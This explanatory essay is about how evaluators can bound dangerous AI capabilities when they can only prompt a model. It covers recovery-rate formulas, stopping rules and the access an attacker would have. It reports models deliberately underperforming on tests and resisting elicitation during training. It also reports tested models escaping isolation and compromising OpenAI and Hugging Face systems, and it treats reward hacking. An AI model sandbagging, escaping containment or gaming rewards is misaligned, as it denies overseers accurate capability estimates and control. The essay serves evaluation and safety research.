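METR (2026) had also tested Opus 5.5 before its release, with 10 business days of API access. It used five tasks, including a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly, and a set of conceptual arguments for the model to reason about. Anthropic described the findings of external testing as consistent with its own. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not intend it to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could edit it,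 and METR approved the final text.

Ten business days is half the time the European Union's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Searching over prompts and scaffolds is usually the strongest method available to evaluators with only API access.

### OpenAI's framework and the official requirements

The European code requires elicitation to match what potential misusers could manage. For an open-weight model, something like OpenAI's simulated attacker seems necessary to meet this requirement. For most closed models, testing a helpful-only version with good prompts and tools may be enough.

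OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of its safety framework under the code, and the framework that California's frontier AI law requires. In it, OpenAI treats a one-time elicitation "as a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. OpenAI adds safety margins and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. It also records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold, which could presumably include a much better scaffold.

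The framework nevertheless states that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. This is compatible with treating scores as lower bounds if the evaluation tests something much easier than the dangerous task and OpenAI also considers other evidence, which includes red-teaming by human experts and resource-intensive evaluations by third parties. But the passage doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular elicitation method, such as prompt optimization or training on the dangerous task, so a reader can't tell how hard the company will try to elicit a capability before it relies on a low score.

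The framework treats deliberate underperformance as a separate risk. A model in the lowest of the three tiers for loss of control may subtly underperform when instructed to. A model in the second tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. If a model reached the second tier, its low scores in biology or cybersecurity would be much weaker evidence that it lacks those capabilities, so OpenAI's confidence in those scores depends partly on its assessment of this risk. The company describes the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except for those concerning self-improvement.

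This uncertainty doesn't matter when a model demonstrates an ability with tools alone, because nobody has to train it further to show that the ability exists. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI had earlier thought Astra might reach this level and then gathered more evidence. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

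Testing such models thoroughly is risky. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company reduced its models' safeguards during internal cybersecurity evaluations to test the risks fully. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of both OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An evaluator who trains a model specifically for hacking should expect at least as much danger and needs to secure the test environment before starting.

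## What a prompting-only result can establish

Suppose an evaluator searches hard for a good prompt, and the best one scores 42% on a test of a dangerous capability. The developer's threshold is 60%. To conclude that the model can't do the dangerous task, the evaluator needs four more premises:

- Anyone who could cause the harm with the model's help could also get it to score 60% on the test.
- The search was strong enough that such people are unlikely to find a much better prompt.
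- Training would not raise the score much above what the search reached.
- The people of concern cannot train the model.

Published arguments of this kind usually don't rely on prompts alone. The standard version in *Safety Cases* (2024) assumes that the model fails the test even after fine-tuning on it, and that fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant abilities. Without that evidence, the evaluator must show either from other tasks or models that training would add little, or that nobody dangerous can train this model. Otherwise, the evaluator knows only that the model can score at least 42%.

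Goemans, Buhl and colleagues suggest in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) that future work attach probabilities to such premises and combine them. If each of the four is 90% likely and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 66%. The model could be harmless even if a premise is false, so the remaining 34% is not the chance that it is dangerous.

### Whether the test represents the risk

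Goemans and colleagues apply the argument to cyberattacks. They start with a scenario that specifies an attacker, a method and a target, such as someone without technical training using a model to find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. They then choose hacking challenges that require similar skills, and ask whether the model raises this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more capable class of attacker. They begin with the easiest routes to harm, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.

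Better prompts can't fix problems with the choice of test or threshold. A low score is reassuring only if the test is no harder than the real attack. A test that makes the model work alone may be harder, because a real attacker can take over the steps the model gets wrong. To set the threshold, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same challenges with only a search engine. Commercial pressure could also tempt evaluators to pick challenges on which the model does badly.

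Prompting can also miss rare successes. If a model fails a challenge 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 3% (the 95% upper confidence limit). At that rate, an attacker who can check answers in private would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 attempts.

### When to stop searching

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends that evaluators put in about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would. It acknowledges that the score can always be improved, so there is no clear place to stop, and it leaves open how much effort is enough.

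METR offers a practical stopping rule. Evaluators fix every defect that is easy to fix, then work on the main causes of failure in a set of practice tasks. They can stop when they have dealt with all the major causes, or with the top five if new kinds of failure keep appearing. They then state that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and ideally a second team tries to prove them wrong. If a second team using different methods raised performance from 42% to only 44%, this would be much better evidence that no easy improvement remains than a flat curve from the original search, because a single search can get stuck, as GEPA did when it started from a defective prompt.

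Evaluators can also test the search on a password-locked model, as METR suggests. If the search misses an ability that the researchers know is there, its failure to find an ability in another model is weak evidence that the ability is absent. The outcome depends on the task and the lock. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), prompts recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions from two kinds of locked model. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning worked on models locked with the paper's new method, which is harder to undo than ordinary password-locking.

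An evaluator can make a low score more informative by giving the model too much help. Greenblatt and colleagues exclude prompts that supply the ability being tested, since these overstate what the model can do. When estimating an upper limit, though, overstating is the safer error. A model that still scores 42% with the relevant manuals, hints and worked examples in its prompt is much less likely to be capable of scoring 60%. If the extra help pushes the score over the threshold, the evaluator would have to remove some of it to find out how much the model contributed.

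### What people could extract and what the model might do

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, separates two purposes of elicitation. *Human-bounding* elicitation estimates the most a person could get out of a model by prompting it, building tools around it or training it. *Generalization-bounding* elicitation estimates how dangerous the model might become if something in real use brings out behaviour that the tests did not. For example, a model might do badly on purpose whenever it recognises a test.

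To estimate the most that attackers could do with a model, evaluators try to do it themselves and compare their labour and skill with the attackers'. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists who might misuse the model and probably be more skilled. If both groups can use only prompts, the team's best score is a reasonable estimate of what the terrorists could reach. The comparison is weaker when the attacker is a hostile state. Goemans and colleagues point out that a state might have a private database of software vulnerabilities, which would give it better training data than the evaluators have.

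Comparing people who write prompts doesn't help when the model itself might be underperforming. Even a hundred contractors may never write the input that would make it perform as well as it can. Redwood Research therefore makes a separate argument for each of two elicitation methods.

Evaluators who prompt a helpful-only model list the behaviours that could lower its score, such as reluctance to do harm, imitation of what a human would say, and deliberate underperformance. They then argue that helpful-only training removed the ones that show up on many tasks. This is fairly easy to argue for reluctance to do harm, because developers can include some dangerous tasks in that training. But a model that underperformed only on a few important tests might never have done so during the training, so evaluators need other reasons to think that kind of underperformance is unlikely. They can check whether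 the score falls below the trend of earlier models, or whether the model fails easy problems while solving hard ones. These checks require some idea of how well the model ought to do, which nobody has for an unusual skill such as fooling a detector that reads the model's internal activations.

An exercise by Taylor and colleagues shows that underperformance is hard to recognise without training the model. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed deliberately. Another team had 160 person-hours to identify the underperformers using prompts, transcripts and measurements of internal activations. It classified only one model correctly. It missed one underperformer and wrongly suspected all three ordinary models. Prompts were the main reason for its mistakes. Even apparently irrelevant prompts raised the scores of some ordinary models, and different models responded to different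 prompts, so comparisons with a trusted model were misleading.

If evaluators instead train the model on the dangerous capability, they have to argue that any underperformance would also occur on the training tasks, and that training would remove it. With few tasks, this argument can easily fail. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, where one test task and none of the training tasks involve colluding with other AI systems. If the model underperforms only on collusion, training never penalises that underperformance. Similarly, when Taylor and colleagues' Llama copy was locked only on hacking, training it on other tasks barely changed its hacking score.

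### How much margin is enough

Suppose the model in the opening example scored 30% with a plain prompt, so the search gained 12 points. Rearranging the formula for performance gap recovered gives an estimate of the score after training:

implied trained score = baseline + (best prompt's score − baseline) / performance gap recovered

| Performance gap recovered | Implied trained score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 43% |
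| 0.5 | 54% |
| 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% |

The implied score reaches the threshold if the search recovered 12/(60 − 30), or 0.4, of the gap. Recovery rates in earlier experiments make the best prompt's 18-point margin below the threshold much less comfortable than it may look. GEPA recovered 0.40 of RL's gain on CodeIO and 0.44 on the hard HoVer problems, which would imply trained scores of 60% and 57% here. Prompts recovered only about 0.2 on the hacking challenges that Taylor and colleagues used, which would imply 90%.

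The formula also magnifies sampling error. If the two scores come from separate sets of 100 questions, each has a standard error of about 5 points. With a recovery rate of 0.5, the implied trained score then has a standard error of about 11 points, even if the rate is exactly right.

The formula can make a model look safer than it is when the search fails. If the best prompt had scored 31% instead of 42%, a recovery rate of 0.5 would imply a trained score of only 32%, because the formula assumes that the search worked as well on this task as it did where the rate was measured. When a search gains almost nothing, it makes more sense to base the estimate on how much training has gained on similar tasks. If training typically adds 25 points, the estimate would be 55%.

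### Calibrating the recovery rate

Evaluators need the formula only when they can't train the model on the dangerous task, so they have to measure the recovery rate on other tasks, usually harmless ones. The rate may differ on the dangerous task for several reasons.

A prompt may recover less on a dangerous task if the developer deliberately left that task out of post-training, because the model would then have more to learn from fine-tuning. Dangerous tasks can also be harder to score. A program can check thousands of answers to mathematics problems, but an expert may have to read each laboratory plan, so the prompt search has fewer and noisier scores to use.

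Good calibration tasks would share these features. A biology evaluation might use harmless laboratory problems that the developer has not trained on and that experts have to grade, with the same search budget and the same model writing the prompts. An outside evaluator with only black-box access could ask the developer to run the training half of the comparison, or calibrate on an open-weight model of similar ability instead. But Taylor and colleagues had trouble with their trusted model, which suggests that recovery rates may differ a lot between models.

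The evaluator should also use the low end of the measured recovery rates. Suppose a search recovers 0.7 of the gap on one calibration task and 0.3 on another. The average of 0.5 implies a trained score of 54%, which is below the threshold, but the separate rates imply 47% and 70%. With more calibration tasks, the evaluator can attach a probability to the upper bound on the trained score. If the dangerous task were a random draw from the same pool as 19 calibration tasks, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of having the lowest recovery rate of the 20. Using the lowest of the 19 measured rates would then give a bound that holds with 95% probability.

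This answers part of the objection that no finite search can prove a model incapable. A participant in the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* accepts that evaluators can't give strict guarantees, but thinks they could predict a range of capabilities and treat a model differently if the 95% upper bound crossed a threshold. However, a dangerous task is not a random draw from a pool of harmless ones, so the real confidence is lower than 95% by an unknown amount. METR suggests comparing projected performance with what agents later achieve, which would at least show whether past margins had been too small.

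### When the trained score misleads

The model's score after training is an imperfect reference, because training may teach the ability it was meant to measure. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), knowing whether the training used supervised fine-tuning or RL isn't enough to tell whether this has happened.

Whether this matters depends on the attacker. Someone who has the weights can also train the model, so the risk estimate should include abilities that training would create. An attacker limited to prompts cannot do this, so a trained score of 70% may greatly overestimate what that attacker could get the model to do.

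A model's score after training can also be too low. Redwood Research worries about ordinary causes, such as too few demonstrations, or demonstrations of human strategies that don't suit a model. On RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to work like the humans could make them worse. A model could also deliberately resist training. *Exploration Hacking* describes models that researchers had trained to avoid successful strategies during RL. These models resisted attempts to bring out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research, although supervised training on good examples quickly restored those abilities.

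A weak training run makes the prompt search appear to recover more of the gain from training than it does. Suppose the search gains 12 points on a calibration task and training gains 24, for a recovery rate of 0.5. If better training would have gained 40 points, the true rate is 0.3, and the implied trained score in the example rises from 54% to 70%. Evaluators should calibrate against the best training they can manage and still leave some margin.

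They need a further margin for later improvements. In a companion report to its guidelines, METR (2024) recommends allowing for improvements that the developer makes before the next evaluation and those that outsiders could make with stolen weights. A comment on *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* notes that a model's most capable version does not yet exist at release, because people later build better scaffolds and specialised fine-tuned versions.

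### Three kinds of access

A prompting-only result is most useful for a closed model that people can reach only through an interface. If the evaluators used a helpful-only version, good tools and a generous budget, and a second team could not do much better, a best score of 42% is reasonable evidence that people limited to prompts won't soon reach 60%. The developer needs separate evidence to rule out that the model underperformed on purpose. The developer can repeat the tests as prompts and scaffolds improve, and restrict the model if the score rises. Redwood Research considers this approach workable as long as the weights stay on secure servers. Outsiders who could test only the released version can conclude less, because refusals may have lowered its score.

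If customers can fine-tune the model, evaluators should too, since they can buy the same service and have little excuse for relying on prompts alone. They should also check whether someone could get harmful training data past the provider's filters.

This kind of access can change after the evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and from January 6, 2027, even active customers will not be able to start new training jobs. Customers can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying base model, so ending the service doesn't remove a dangerous version that already exists. Another company may also offer training for the same model. In February 2026, Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for its existing customers (*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and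 gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila, 2026). Evaluators therefore have to check every company that hosts the model before assuming that nobody can train it.

When a model's weights are open, anyone can train it, so evaluators are no longer competing with a limited group of attackers. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could assemble a team that stands in for the entire machine-learning research community. Goemans and colleagues add that a developer can't effectively take an open model offline, so the model's safety case needs more foresight. A prompt that scored above 60% would be enough to show a problem. If the best prompt scored 42%, the developer would still need evidence about training before concluding that release was safe, preferably from training the model itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Results from a very similar model might be enough if they were far below the threshold.

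### The same reasoning for reward hacks

A search for reward hacks has the same asymmetry. If a prompt search finds a way to earn full reward without doing the task, the environment has a flaw, and the developer can fix it without first working out whether training would have found it. If the search finds nothing, the environment may be sound, or the search may have missed a flaw that training will find. Because the developer is about to train the model, this case is more like one with open weights than one with a closed model.

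Developers could calibrate these searches by planting exploits. Suppose they plant 20, and a search finds 15 of them along with 6 real exploits that nobody planted. If the search is equally likely to find either kind, it has found about three quarters of the real exploits, so there are probably about 8, with 2 still missing. If it had found no real exploits, any one in the environment would still have had a one in four chance of being missed. These estimates are probably too optimistic, because people tend to plant the kinds of exploit they can think of, and a language model that searches for exploits may think of the same ones.

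How much hacking occurs will depend on how many exploits remain and how exposed they are. A missed exploit is still easier to correct than a missed capability in a model with open weights. The developer can monitor the training run, stop it and repair the environment, but cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.
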